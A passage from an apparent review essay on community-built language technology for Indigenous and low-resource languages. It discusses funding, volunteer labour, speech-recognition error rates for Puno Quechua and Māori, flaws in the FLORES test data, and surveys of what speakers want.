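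Awal shows how a funder can influence a project without dictating anything. Public money from Catalonia paid for it, and the promotional material was mostly in Catalan. Öktem and Boudichat acknowledge that this material kept them from reaching people in Morocco, and that the project's scope did not allow for partners outside Catalonia. The project reached speakers who lived near its funders, and the data reflects the languages those speakers use. Of Awal's 6,421 translations, 53% pair Tamazight with Catalan or Spanish, and only 12% pair it with French or any form of Arabic, the languages a Tamazight speaker in Morocco or Algeria is most likely to need.

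Papa Reo is the best evidence that a project can take outside money and still set its own direction. The government paid for almost all of its research programme, but the radio station that runs it already had a mission, an archive and owners to answer to when it applied. The grant was long and its subject broad, which left the station room to follow its own priorities. The next grant may leave less room, particularly if it comes with commercial targets.

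Funding does not always displace what speakers want, but it is more likely to when funders decide the uses in advance and applicants have no other income. The organisers of LINGUA Africa could help measure the problem by publishing a summary of the 800 applications, showing the uses proposed and which of them won funding. Applicants will have tailored their ideas to the call, so the summary would understate any disagreement. A funder could also reserve one category for whatever a community wants to do.

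### Unpaid work

Sloane and colleagues argued that organisations should recognise participation as work and pay for it. This seems clearly right when a company collects data for its own product. It is less clear for a Hula speaker who helps translate a Bible for her own church. People also cook for weddings and coach canoe teams without pay, and they would find it odd to be called exploited.

Awal and the Puno Quechua team release their data openly, so a large company can improve a commercial product with sentences that volunteers typed for points or spoke for a voucher. The volunteers may be happy with this, since a better commercial translator would serve them too, but the company doesn't have to pay them. Te Hiku also used thousands of unpaid readers in 2018, but it promised to look after their recordings.

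Relying on volunteers also affects who takes part. Academics and activists dominated Awal, and many of them already worked on the language. A cleaner who has two jobs and speaks perfect Tarifit, one of the Moroccan dialects, would find it harder to give up a weekend. The Hula payments are relevant here because they move money from townspeople to the villagers who do most of the translating. Small payments will not make a dataset representative, but they can help people take part who could not otherwise spare the time.

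The records only partly support the usual reply that projects stop without outside money. Masakhane's volunteers trained 46 models and evaluated nine languages in their first year or so. The Hula speakers had no grant for the translation work but collected nearly twice as many sentences as Awal, which slowed down despite having public funding. Many unfunded projects must also have ended without anyone writing a paper, so nobody knows how often they fail.

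Money seems to matter more once a project has to keep a service running. A volunteer can translate fifty sentences and stop without harming anyone, but if the person who maintains a transcription service leaves, its users lose it. Māori radio also depends on funding to keep services running. A national news bulletin in te reo Māori still had listeners and committed journalists when Scoop's *Disgraceful Decision* reported that it would end on 31 March 2026, after nearly twenty years, because its funding agency had lost a quarter of its money.

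Papa Reo will probably face this problem in 2027. Te Hiku will still have its archive, its models, its server and any remaining broadcasting income. If that income can support a small technical team, the grant will have paid for something permanent. Otherwise, northern speakers could be left with a recogniser that nobody is paid to repair.

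## Performance measurements: community-built and general systems

Large companies now offer speech recognisers for hundreds of languages, including some whose speakers have built their own. Testing both kinds of system on the same recordings should help show whether speakers' involvement leads to better software, but researchers have rarely done this. The most detailed comparison is of systems for Puno Quechua, the Peruvian variety whose speakers held a recording campaign in early 2026.

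The general system in that comparison is Omnilingual ASR, which Meta released in November 2025. Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) report in *Omnilingual ASR* that it covers more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which had no recogniser before.

### The Puno Quechua comparison

Huaman and colleagues built their own recogniser in two stages. They started with XLS-R, a model already trained on 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages, and trained it further on 65 hours of untranscribed Puno Quechua audio. At this stage the software hides short stretches of sound and the model learns to pick the missing piece out of a set of decoys, so it can learn the sounds of a language without transcripts.

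They then fine-tuned the model on transcribed speech: 30.5 hours read from prepared sentences, 5.5 hours of spontaneous speech with transcripts that people had checked, and 30 hours of spontaneous speech with automatic transcripts.

The finished model has 317 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, while the largest version of Omnilingual has about 7.8 billion. The table gives word error rates (WER). The last column covers 16 minutes of radio and social media speech from outside the campaign.

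| System | Scripted | Spontaneous | Radio and social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnilingual, largest version | 26.6% | 11.1% | 23.7% |
| Omnilingual, a smaller version | 25.9% | 17.9% | 24.4% |
| MMS, an older Meta model | 35.0% | 36.4% | 38.0% |
| Fine-tuned model, human-checked transcripts only | 1.2% | 13.6% | 35.0% |
| Fine-tuned model, with automatic transcripts added | 2.1% | 3.2% | 27.4% |

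On the campaign's own recordings, the final model made less than a tenth as many errors as Omnilingual on scripted speech and less than a third as many on spontaneous speech. Omnilingual did better on radio and social media.

The radio test has only 16 minutes of speech. If that contains 1,500 words, the gap of 3.7 points is about 55 words, which a few difficult clips could account for. But Huaman and colleagues fine-tuned several models in several ways, and all of them did worse than Omnilingual on this test, so the direction of the result is probably right. Omnilingual's advantage more likely comes from training on many kinds of recording than from its size, because its smaller version also beat every fine-tuned model.

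The small model, however, needs about 2 GB of graphics memory, compared with about 30 GB for the largest Omnilingual model, so a school in Puno could run it on an ordinary computer.

WER also exaggerates some of the differences, because Quechua words are long. The character error rate applies the same formula to letters. On scripted speech, Omnilingual has a WER of 26.6% but a character error rate of 6.2%. MMS, which Huaman and colleagues had to set to the neighbouring Cuzco variety, has a lower character error rate of 5.3%, despite its higher WER.

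### Why the test favoured the local model

Huaman and colleagues took their scripted and spontaneous test clips from the same collection as the training clips. The two sets share topics, spelling habits and probably many voices, and they may also share sentences. *Quechua Speech Datasets in Common Voice* (Huaman, Huaman and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier stage of the collection, when 14 speakers had recorded 12 hours from 2,065 sentences. If a clip lasts five seconds, that is about 8,600 clips, or about four readings of each sentence.

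A random split would put one person's reading of a sentence in the training set and another person's reading of it in the test set. The 2026 paper does not report keeping speakers or sentences separate between the two sets. The collection has grown since 2025, but a WER of 2% would be much less impressive if the model had been trained on the same sentences it was tested on.

Cornish shows how large this effect can be. Bartley and Ragni (2025), in *How I Built ASR for Endangered Languages with a Spoken Dictionary*, fine-tuned Whisper on 39 hours of Cornish read by one person. The model's WER was 7.7% on other recordings of that person reading and 72.6% on an interview with someone else. The interview lasted only five minutes, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

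Their experiments with Manx, the Celtic language of the Isle of Man, suggest that recording more speakers would help. A recogniser trained on 102 minutes of speech from many people had a WER of 34.9% on recordings made for learners, compared with 79.4% for one trained on the same amount from a single person. The first training set also covered more kinds of speech, so the number of voices may not explain the whole difference. A campaign with 151 contributors therefore has a technical advantage over a studio session with one good reader, whoever runs the campaign.

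The two sets of Quechua results may not come from the same clips. Huaman and colleagues tested the general systems on samples of 1,000 files, and the fine-tuned models on 1.53 hours of scripted speech and 16 minutes of spontaneous speech. It is unclear from their description whether they drew 1,000 files of each kind or 1,000 in all. If they drew 1,000 of each, the spontaneous samples must differ, since 1,000 clips would fit into 16 minutes only if they averaged less than a second. If they drew 1,000 in all, the samples could be identical.

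### How much of the local model came from Meta

The 30 hours of automatic transcripts came from Omnilingual's largest model. Without them, the fine-tuned model had a word error rate of 13.6% on spontaneous speech, worse than Omnilingual's 11.1%. Adding them lowered the rate to 3.2%.

A model can plausibly outperform the one that wrote its training transcripts. If Omnilingual gets a common word right in most clips and wrong in different ways in the rest, the correct version dominates the training data. The checked transcripts also teach the local model the project's spelling. However, the local model won on spontaneous speech only with the help of automatic transcripts from Meta's model, and those transcripts made it slightly worse on scripted speech.

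XLS-R, the model that Huaman and colleagues started from, is also Meta's. Omnilingual was probably trained on Puno Quechua recordings from the same community. Keren and colleagues list 9.9 hours of Puno Quechua training speech, and their sources include Common Voice, the Mozilla site where the volunteers recorded themselves. In October 2025 the volunteers' collection there had 12 hours of read speech, and other speakers had checked nearly nine and a half of them. If Meta used those recordings, the comparison is between two Meta models that were both trained on recordings by Puno Quechua speakers.

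At Meta, Keren and colleagues fine-tuned small models for eleven languages, with 5 to 10 hours of speech each, and compared them with the largest Omnilingual model. For Puno Quechua, the general Omnilingual model did slightly better, getting 1.3% of characters wrong against 1.5% for the best small model. In the Peruvian project's scripted test, the project's best model did better, getting 0.2% wrong against 6.2% for an updated version of the Omnilingual model. Each team's test favoured the kind of system that team was promoting, which is a good reason to distrust both margins.

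Small single-language models outperformed the largest Omnilingual model in seven of Meta's eleven languages. For Nigerian Fulfulde, the largest Omnilingual model had a character error rate of 26.8%, compared with 14.4% for the best single-language model. A general model of the same size as the single-language one reached 16.3%, so most of the gap did not come from specialising in Fulfulde. Meta's engineers built the single-language models themselves, without handing any decisions to speakers. Local recordings clearly improve a recogniser for the kind of speech they contain, but neither comparison shows that it matters who controls the project.

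### Te Hiku's accuracy and its rivals

NVIDIA reports that Te Hiku's recogniser is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% accurate for speech that mixes Māori and English, but it does not name the test recordings. In 2024 the NZ Herald repeated the 92% figure for Te Hiku's tools and called them the best in the world. Such a ranking requires testing other companies' systems on the same recordings.

In 2024, *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues at Te Hiku, compared their own models with several versions of Whisper and Meta's MMS. They wrote a new test, Te Taumata, because they considered the existing one, FLEURS, very poor. FLEURS consists of people reading translated Wikipedia sentences aloud.

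| | Te Taumata | FLEURS (Māori part) |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 37 | 4 |
| Sentences | 4,835 | 1,211 |
| Different sentences | 4,588 | 421 |
| Different words | 6,402 | 2,033 |
| Kind of speech | Mostly interviews and conversation | Reading aloud |

Te Taumata has separate parts for different speakers. The most important part covers four native speakers born before 1930, who grew up with little English at home. Other parts cover younger first-language speakers, people who learned Māori later, New Zealand English, and community meetings where people switch between languages.

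As Te Hiku's model got better at transcribing the oldest speakers, it got steadily worse on FLEURS and slightly worse on younger first-language speakers and mixed speech. An outside engineer who checked only FLEURS would have concluded that the project was failing to improve the model. Duncan and colleagues accepted the losses because the community's priority was the sound of native speakers.

The criticism of FLEURS's Māori data is convincing. Two of the four Māori readers pronounce the language poorly, and some misread sentences, so those recordings don't match their transcripts. The translator described heavy traffic as *taumaha*, which means physically or emotionally heavy. Māori people appear in only four sentences, all about their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago.

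But Te Taumata's recordings come from Te Hiku's own archive and favour the speech of the Far North, and its transcripts follow Te Hiku's spelling guidelines. A good score shows that a system suits that archive, but not that it is the right choice for a museum in the South Island.

There is little independent evidence on the same question. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) tested Whisper on interviews in English, Cantonese, Taishanese and te reo Māori. The best configuration had an overall WER of 12.1%, good enough for a first draft. Some configurations, though, did badly at detecting and transcribing non-English passages. An oral historian might need those passages most, and an average over four languages can hide how badly they were transcribed.

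WER also counts every word error equally, however serious it is to speakers. Te Hiku saw this when a model with a better score began to misspell northern verbs. Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026), in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, give two more cases. Yoruba uses high, mid and low tones to tell words apart, and Xhosa and Zulu have click consonants. Cunningham and colleagues propose counting lost tones and clicks separately and letting speakers judge how serious each error is. Neither the Quechua nor the Māori comparison gives such scores, so the published figures don't show whether a local system is better or worse in the ways that matter most to speakers.

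### What speakers found in the test data

Every score depends on the reference answer being right. In 2022 Julia Kreutzer and a large group of co-authors audited multilingual datasets, most of which developers had collected automatically from the web. They found wrong translations and mismatched sentence pairs. They also found text labelled as the wrong language, as Nekoto's team did in Namibia.

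That audit is now four years old and mostly covered training data. Errors in test data can do more damage, because researchers share the same tests. FLORES is the best-known translation test for smaller languages. Meta's researchers took 3,001 sentences from the English Wikipedia and had professionals translate them into 101 languages, later more than 200.

For *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024) asked native speakers to review the two public parts of the FLORES dataset sentence by sentence. The table shows how many sentences needed at least one correction.

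| Language | First part (997 sentences) | Second part (1,012 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 63.4% | 6.9% |
| isiZulu | 19.1% | 22.3% |
| Xitsonga | Not reviewed | 8.2% |
| Northern Sotho | 6.7% | 6.1% |

Some of the mistakes are serious. The isiZulu version translated Whitehall, the London street, as a white wall. A Northern Sotho sentence about a birth by Caesarean section implied that the baby, Nadia, was also the patient. The Hausa version translated the organisation name Planned Parenthood word for word.

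Many of the Hausa sentences were so unclear that the reviewers suspected a machine had written them. The reviewers compared the sentences with Google Translate's output and found few exact matches, but several of the same wrong word choices. If their suspicion is right, the Hausa test partly measures how closely a system resembles an old version of Google Translate, and a system that writes better Hausa scores lower.

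The two Hausa figures are hard to reconcile, since both parts came from the same translation process. The reviewers may have been stricter with the first part. In the second, the sentences they corrected needed about 40 edits per 100 words, compared with 19 in the first, which suggests that they left smaller errors alone. The second part probably still contains many errors.

Speakers of other languages have found similar problems. For *Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages* (2022), a linguist who speaks Yoruba checked a random sample of 57% of the Yoruba part and found inconsistent spelling and wrong tone marks. Öktem and Boudichat say that the Tamazight part needs correcting too. Duncan and colleagues found basic grammatical mistakes in the Māori part, which is the source of FLEURS's Māori sentences.

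Speakers did help make FLORES. Meta's team used professional translators, and reviewers for each language scored a 20% sample, which had to reach 90 out of 100. The errors still got through, which is better evidence for thorough checking by people who can insist on changes than for simply hiring native speakers. Native speakers also make mistakes. An example table in Abdulmumin and colleagues' own paper swaps the Northern Sotho and Xitsonga sentences.

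They also did not run any translation systems on the corrected sentences, so nobody can tell from their work whether the corrections change which system ranks first. The corrected files are public, so running this experiment would take little effort.

### Will general models make community projects unnecessary?

Omnilingual has strengthened the case against community projects. It is free, covers Puno Quechua, and did best on the radio test. It can also be used on languages that were absent from its training. The user supplies a few recordings with transcripts, which the model uses as examples when transcribing a new recording, without further training. With ten examples, the character error rate for unseen languages averaged 14.4%. A sceptic could reasonably question whether 151 people should spend two months recording themselves if ten clips are enough.

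A character error rate of 14.4% is high. If errors fell at random, a six-letter word would have about a 39% chance (0.856⁶) of being correct, so around six in ten such words would contain a mistake. Real errors cluster, so the true figure is lower, but the transcript would still be too inaccurate to publish, though it might help someone search an archive.

Large language models are improving quickly and may close the gap, but public tests in smaller languages lag behind them. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in over 100 languages, now includes results for 2026 models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three already have successors. The organisers left out Claude Opus because they expected testing it to cost $400, more than all the other closed systems combined.

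*The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), for Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, the two written forms of Oshiwambo, was still a plan in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Neither source shows how well the strongest current models translate Oshikwanyama or transcribe a Māori elder's speech. Chatbots' ability to write standard Māori does not show how well they handle a northern accent.

General models also depend on recordings that somebody had to collect. Meta supported or commissioned four collections for Omnilingual:

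| Collection | Hours | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| African Next Voices, led by universities in Kenya and South Africa and by Data Science Nigeria | 7,200 | 13 |
| Recordings by new Common Voice communities | 1,940 | 177 |
| Lanfrica/NaijaVoices | 110 | 11 |
| Recordings that Meta commissioned through vendors | 3,350 | 348 |

Together these come to 12,600 hours. That is 10% of the 120,710 hours that Keren and colleagues state as their total, but the hours they list for all their sources add up to 177,700, which would make the share 7%.

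To measure the effect of this small share, Keren and colleagues trained one version of the model without the Common Voice and commissioned recordings. For languages that appear only in those recordings, the character error rate was 47.0% without them and 22.6% with them. For 13 languages that also had data from elsewhere, it was 39.5% without them and 11.5% with them. The test clips came from the same two collections, so the benefit on other speech is probably smaller.

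The experiment cannot separate the effect of the volunteers' recordings from that of the commissioned ones. For the commissioned recordings, vendors paid people to answer questions such as whether a few close friends are better than many acquaintances. Speakers could skip questions and go off topic, and one began by imagining life as a bird and ended up describing how local birds nest. But Meta decided what the recordings were for. General models therefore need recordings of speakers, but the experiment is not evidence that speakers must also run the projects.

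Speakers were useful as checkers. Meta asked speakers working for one vendor to check small samples collected by another, and the language label was wrong for 20 of 206 languages. Transcription was also harder when someone other than the speaker typed it, sometimes from handwritten notes. *Swivuriso* (2025), which describes the South African part of African Next Voices, cites the FLORES corrections as a reason to heavily involve native speakers.

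General systems can continue to benefit from speakers after release. Öktem and Boudichat say that Google Translate's Tamazight was poor at first and gradually improved with speakers' feedback. They do not measure the improvement, and Google presumably made other changes in the meantime.

Local projects depend on companies in turn. The Quechua team used Omnilingual, and a University of Waikato report on a Māori language model lists Google Translate output among the training text, along with a Māori Bible and parliamentary debates. Machine translation is an easy way to get more text, but the model may reproduce Google's mistakes, so a speaker needs to check at least a sample of the translations.

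The objection is right about a community that wants a basic transcriber, which no longer has much reason to build one from nothing. It could start with Omnilingual, add its own recordings and correct the result. Fine-tuning the smallest version took Meta an hour on 32 graphics processors, which is within reach of a university partner. Huaman and colleagues did not fine-tune Omnilingual itself, which would be the most useful model to try next for Puno Quechua.

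The objection is much weaker against projects like Te Hiku's. Even if a company built a better Māori speech recogniser, it would have no reason to prioritise speakers born before 1930. The station would also have to send its archive to that company, unless it could run the model on its own machines.

### The missing experiment

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of giving speakers control. The Quechua systems differ in size, training data and the tests they suit. Te Hiku's system differs from Whisper in all these ways and in purpose. The 2020 Masakhane evaluation included no competing system.

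As with translation, a proper test would give speakers and outsiders the same budget and the same amount of data, so that only the decision-makers differ. Two teams could work on the same language in neighbouring districts. Each would hire the same number of native speakers at the same pay, record 20 hours and fine-tune the same model. A speakers' committee would choose the topics, voices, spelling and release date in one district, and an outside team would choose them in the other. People from neither team would then collect new recordings in both districts, including radio and family conversation, and judge the transcripts blind.

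One language would not be enough, because a single energetic organiser could decide the result. If the gap in WER between paired teams has a standard deviation of 5 points across languages, and control by speakers lowers WER by 3 points on average, researchers would need about ((1.96 + 0.84) × 5 / 3)² ≈ 22 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. That is a large programme, though far smaller than Omnilingual's collection in 348 languages.

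Fixing the hours would also remove one advantage a committee might have, which is persuading more people to record. A second round could fix only the money and let each team collect as much as it can. The hardest case is a committee that decides to spend the money on a language teacher. The researchers would have no error rate for that district, but they should count the decision as a result instead of dropping the district.

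## Interviews and surveys: what speakers and participants say

Researchers have to ask people whether they wanted a speech recogniser and whether they gained anything from having one, because a word error rate (WER) can't show either. The answers depend on whom the researchers ask and what choices they offer.

### What people ask for

For *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (2023), Mager, Mager and colleagues surveyed 22 activists, teachers and community leaders from Indigenous peoples of the Americas, including Quechua, Maya and Zapotec. They recruited volunteers online and through personal contacts, and also interviewed two at length. The first author belongs to an Indigenous community in Mexico.

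Most respondents wanted machine translation, which surprised the researchers. They thought it could help in hospitals, government offices and classrooms, and raise the standing of their languages. Fifteen favoured translating everyday conversation, and 14 favoured medicine and health. They worried most about bad translations, especially of cultural terms. Some also valued not being understood by outsiders, because their communities use the language to keep meetings private, which would be harder with more accurate translation.

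*Not always about you* (Liu, Richardson and colleagues, 2022) reports an informal survey of 23 teachers of endangered languages from four communities in North America. Richardson, one of the two lead authors, belongs to the Karuk people of northern California, whose language has about 25 speakers. Nineteen of the teachers thought speech recognition could be useful, and 22 thought the same of learning apps. But it is easy to agree that a tool "could" be useful, and the teachers' comments were less enthusiastic. One objected that speech recognition takes money from communities and "doesn't create new speakers". Many preferred video, because learners can watch an elder's mouth and face.

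A Karuk elder wanted all the speakers to meet and talk at least once a month. The survey did not ask teachers to choose between a speech recogniser and paying for such meetings. Arnstein saw the same weakness in the surveys about playgrounds.

Liu and colleagues also found 163 languages mentioned in the abstracts of NLP papers about "low-resource" languages. Ninety-nine were widely spoken and well supported, such as Danish and Bengali, and only 25 had few speakers and little support. A method that works for Danish may be useless for Karuk, because Karuk will never have as many recordings.

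The researchers began their own project on Cayuga, a language with about 50 elderly first-language speakers, by asking the community whether software that splits words into their meaningful parts would help. Teachers there already found it useful to colour-code the parts of long verbs for their students, so the researchers had a classroom use in mind before they trained a model.

For *It's how you do things that matters* (2024), Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson interviewed 17 researchers who work in or with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities in Australia. All 17 insisted that projects must start from a community need. Most said communities mainly wanted to pass on their culture through language. Several asked for better ways to search archives, particularly audio, and for storage that would outlast any one app. Others wanted tools for contact languages such as Kriol, as Bird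 does.

All three authors worked at Google during the study. Most of the interviewees were not Indigenous, and none came from the Torres Strait Islander community. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what experienced researchers think communities want. Many of these researchers have probably known the same families for years, but their views may still differ from what the families would say themselves.

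### Larger groups, and people who build the tools

The largest of these surveys comes from Indonesia. Al Kautsar, Susanto and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?*, collected 811 valid responses from speakers of 70 languages, mostly through the authors' professional networks. Respondents rated six kinds of tool, and the researchers converted the ratings into a score between 0 and 1:

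score = (3 × "very important" + 2 × "important" + 1 × "not very important") / (3 × all answers)

Search scored highest at 0.860, followed by translation at 0.771, with digital assistants last at 0.664. The researchers calculated the translation score from how many uses of translation each person ticked, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. People most often wanted to translate from their regional language into Indonesian.

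*What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (2024) surveyed 327 German dialect speakers about language technology. Assistants that understand dialect ranked first. Translation from dialect into Standard German ranked only fifth, probably because most respondents already know Standard German. Some respondents were active in dialect preservation, so the researchers also ranked the answers without them. Assistants still came first, but translation dropped out of the top five.

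In Indonesia, the 196 speakers of threatened languages rated all six tools above the average, while the 17 speakers of languages close to extinction rated five of the six well below it. A government official told the researchers about one such language, Beilel, which only five pairs of siblings even barely understand. The community has turned down offers to revive it.

Al Kautsar and colleagues conclude that developers should act before languages reach this stage. But they compared different languages at one point in time, so their survey can't show that earlier tools would have kept a language alive. Seventeen people are also too few to represent all such languages, though the Beilel speakers clearly answered no.

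Respondents also tended to give low ratings to tools they did not know. This supports a suggestion from Cooper and colleagues' interviewees that technologists should show communities existing tools and let them experiment before asking what they need.

People who already work with African languages often want tools more basic than a chatbot. *Consultative engagement of stakeholders toward a roadmap for African language technologies* (Siminyu, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 experts, including writers, translators and developers. Writers wanted spell checkers that could handle their accents and recognise their own names, and dictionaries that gave correct pronunciations. Some were learning their heritage language as adults and hoped it would be easier for their children.

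Siminyu and Abbott found these experts through Masakhane and interviewed them in English. Most of the experts became co-authors, which let them correct the account but also means that the network was largely interviewing its own circle. The team listed groups that technology might miss, such as rural women, refugees and people who can't read, but left their views for later work.

### Scripture, spelling and ownership

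Mager and colleagues asked which subjects could be harmful to translate by machine. Most people could not think of any, and religion was the next most common answer. Some feared that outsiders would learn ceremonial secrets or healers' songs, while others objected to Western religion. In the first author's community, Zoquipan, a translated Bible had set off a conflict among residents.

Mager and colleagues therefore advise researchers to avoid the Bible unless they have a close relationship with the community. For many languages, that would rule out the only sizeable parallel corpus. The advice would also not suit the Hula speakers, who began their project because they wanted their Bible sooner. A developer training one model on hundreds of Bibles cannot know which communities would object.

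Speakers disagree about standard spelling too. One of Mager and colleagues' respondents feared that experts would try to standardise a language with many variants, and called this a "tremendous mistake". Liu and colleagues also regard variation as part of a healthy language. But two volunteer editors of the Nigerian Pidgin Wikipedia, interviewed for *Does Generative AI speak Nigerian-Pidgin?* (2024), had helped create a standard way of writing, which they teach to newcomers. Their efforts helped the language get its own Wikipedia edition.

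These positions may suit different purposes. An encyclopedia with many authors needs some common spelling, whereas a teacher may want learners to hear how each elder speaks. Software can help by accepting several spellings in a search box, but a speech recogniser has to output a specific spelling for each word, so someone still has to choose which spelling it uses.

In Mager and colleagues' survey, 29.4% of answers about ownership favoured the community, 20.6% the speakers who took part and about 17% the outside researchers. These percentages fit a total of 34 answers better than one from each of the 22 respondents, so people could probably choose more than one. Many also wanted the data to be public. One respondent complained that academics and libraries held recordings that the community could not access. In Indonesia, 11% of respondents opposed using public data to build tools for regional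 languages.

The respondents in the Americas favoured publishing experimental translation systems by about 12 to 10. Supporters expected people to correct the systems' mistakes over time, while opponents feared that learners would pick up those mistakes first.

### Who gets asked

Some consultations are too small to reveal any disagreement. *Advancing Uto-Aztecan Language Technologies* (2025), on a Comanche project, reports an interview with only one person, a man of Comanche and Rarámuri descent who had learned neither language from his family. He described struggling as a child to talk to Rarámuri people in Mexico. His experience helps explain why someone might want language tools, but not what fluent Comanche speakers would ask for.

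The language of the interview also matters. All but one of Mager and colleagues' respondents filled in the form in Spanish, so the survey could hardly reach people who speak only an Indigenous language. For *Re-educating Educated Ones* (2026), researchers interviewed eleven Chakma speakers, including teachers, writers and students, in Chakma, a language of the Chittagong Hill Tracts in Bangladesh. They held six of the interviews in person, at places such as homes and learning centres.

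Individual interviews don't suit everyone. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* describes "yarning", in which a group tells stories without a fixed list of questions. This fits Indigenous customs that put the group before the individual. But people may be less willing to contradict an elder in a group, so researchers who want to find disagreements might need individual interviews as well.

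### Thirty-seven answers from Masakhane

Nekoto and colleagues report on a voluntary survey of Masakhane's members in February 2020. Of the 37 respondents, 32 (86.5%) said the community had helped them find mentors or collaborators.

It is unclear how many people could have answered the survey. Orife and colleagues counted 144 participants at about the time it was held, which would make the response rate 26%. But Nekoto and colleagues say that membership grew by 30% between the survey and May. If the network had 400 participants in May, it had about 300 at the time of the February survey, and 12% of them replied.

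The main problem is self-selection. People who had found a mentor were probably still active in the network and willing to fill in a form, while anyone who asked for help, got no reply and left would probably never have seen it. Even with the lower membership count, 107 people did not answer. The true share who had found a mentor or collaborator could be anywhere from 22%, if none of those 107 had, to 97%, if all of them had.

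The small sample matters less. If the 37 had been chosen at random, the true share would probably lie between 72% and 94%, which would still be a good result. More volunteers would narrow that range but would not correct for the missing people. To do that, the organisers would have needed to contact a random selection of members, including inactive ones, and follow up until most had answered.

The result is plausible for active members, since new groups of collaborators did publish together, but it describes the network's first months. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) reports over 2,000 members, and newcomers may find it easier or harder to get a mentor's attention in a group that size.

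### Eight Hula translators

Olewale and colleagues asked translators on Vavanagi, the Hula website, to complete the System Usability Scale. This standard questionnaire has ten statements about a product, each rated from 1 to 5, and the ratings convert into a score from 0 to 100. The usual estimate of the average product's score is about 68. Eight of the 77 translators answered, and their mean score was 73.4.

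With so few people, one dissatisfied user can noticeably change the mean. A ninth translator who gave the site 30 would have lowered it to 68.6, about average. Translators who found the site frustrating had also probably stopped using it, and elders who are uncomfortable writing Hula may never have started.

The individual answers are more useful than the total. Translators strongly disagreed that the site was unnecessarily complex (1.5 out of 5) but were lukewarm about using it frequently (3.4). Olewale and colleagues reasonably point out that people use the site for one specific task. In comments, translators asked to see similar sentences that others had already translated and to enter more than one Hula version of a sentence. They also valued audio for recording correct pronunciation.

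So the eight answers give some evidence that the site is easy to use, but none about whether a Hula translator would be useful.

### Use, learning, careers and children

Speakers tend to care more about what happens after a project delivers its tools. The evidence on this is thin.

| Outcome | Best available evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Developers' impressions and plans | Asserted |
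| Learners' progress | Viewers' own reports about Māori television | Self-reported, but not about language software |
| Jobs and research careers | Counts of papers, and a claim about people trained | Papers counted; effect on careers asserted |
| Transmission to children | Parents' reports about Māori television | Self-reported, but not about language software |

In Waatea News' *Rongo AI fixing Māori pronunciation* (2022), Suzanne Duncan of Te Hiku said people were "loving" the chance to practise for ten minutes a day without anybody watching. She was well placed to hear from users, but she was also launching the app, so a count of learners who finished the lessons would be better evidence.

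People may also ask for tools they would not use much. German dialect speakers rated dialect assistants highly, but *Versteasch du mi?* (2026) suggests that speakers in South Tyrol, a German-speaking part of Italy, would be unlikely to adopt dialect tools. They consider themselves proficient in Standard German and associate language technology with English and other standard languages. This is also a prediction, which only usage records could confirm or refute.

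The closest figures on learning concern Whakaata Māori, the Māori television service. According to Te Ao Māori News' *Social impact of Whakaata Māori far exceeds its funding* (2025), 82% of active learners said their Māori had improved, and 69% of parents said their children used more Māori language and customs at home. The service promoted these results as proof of its value, but families who watch Māori television may already be making an effort to use Māori at home. Still, Te Hiku could ask Rongo's users the same questions at little cost.

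Masakhane has helped some careers, since several early members went on to lead research or found companies. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) claims that it has trained more than 100 African data scientists, but this could mean that they started new careers or only that they completed a tutorial. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025) cites a count of 734 papers on African languages between 2019 and 2024. This shows that the field is active, but not how many authors would have become researchers without Masakhane.

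A follow-up would be fairly easy, because the 33 people who contributed models in 2020 are named on GitHub. A researcher could find out what they do now and compare them with people who attended the same machine learning school but did not join Masakhane.

Transmission to children is the hardest outcome to measure and probably the most important. Meighan (2021), in *Decolonizing the digital landscape*, reviews three decades of digital technology in Indigenous language revitalisation and describes transmission between generations as a common goal. Te Mātāwai (2025), a Māori-led language body that helped to fund the Rongo app, considers te reo Māori safe only when that transmission is uninterrupted. The app's download figures could not show whether this standard had been met.

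Software can at most contribute to this. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), on the Hakka language, argues that AI cannot replace relationships between people, and that lasting use depends on families, schools and speakers themselves. It also warns that a tool may give people another way to rely on the dominant language. A teenager might use a Hula–English translator to write to a grandparent in Hula, or might stop learning Hula because the phone can translate what the grandparent says.

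The Hula reviewers have noticed that teenagers in the village often speak Tok Pisin with one another, even though they understand their parents' Hula. The project could count how often teenagers choose each language now, and again a few years after the translator arrives. It would need to compare the results with those from a similar village without the translator, since the teenagers' habits are already changing.
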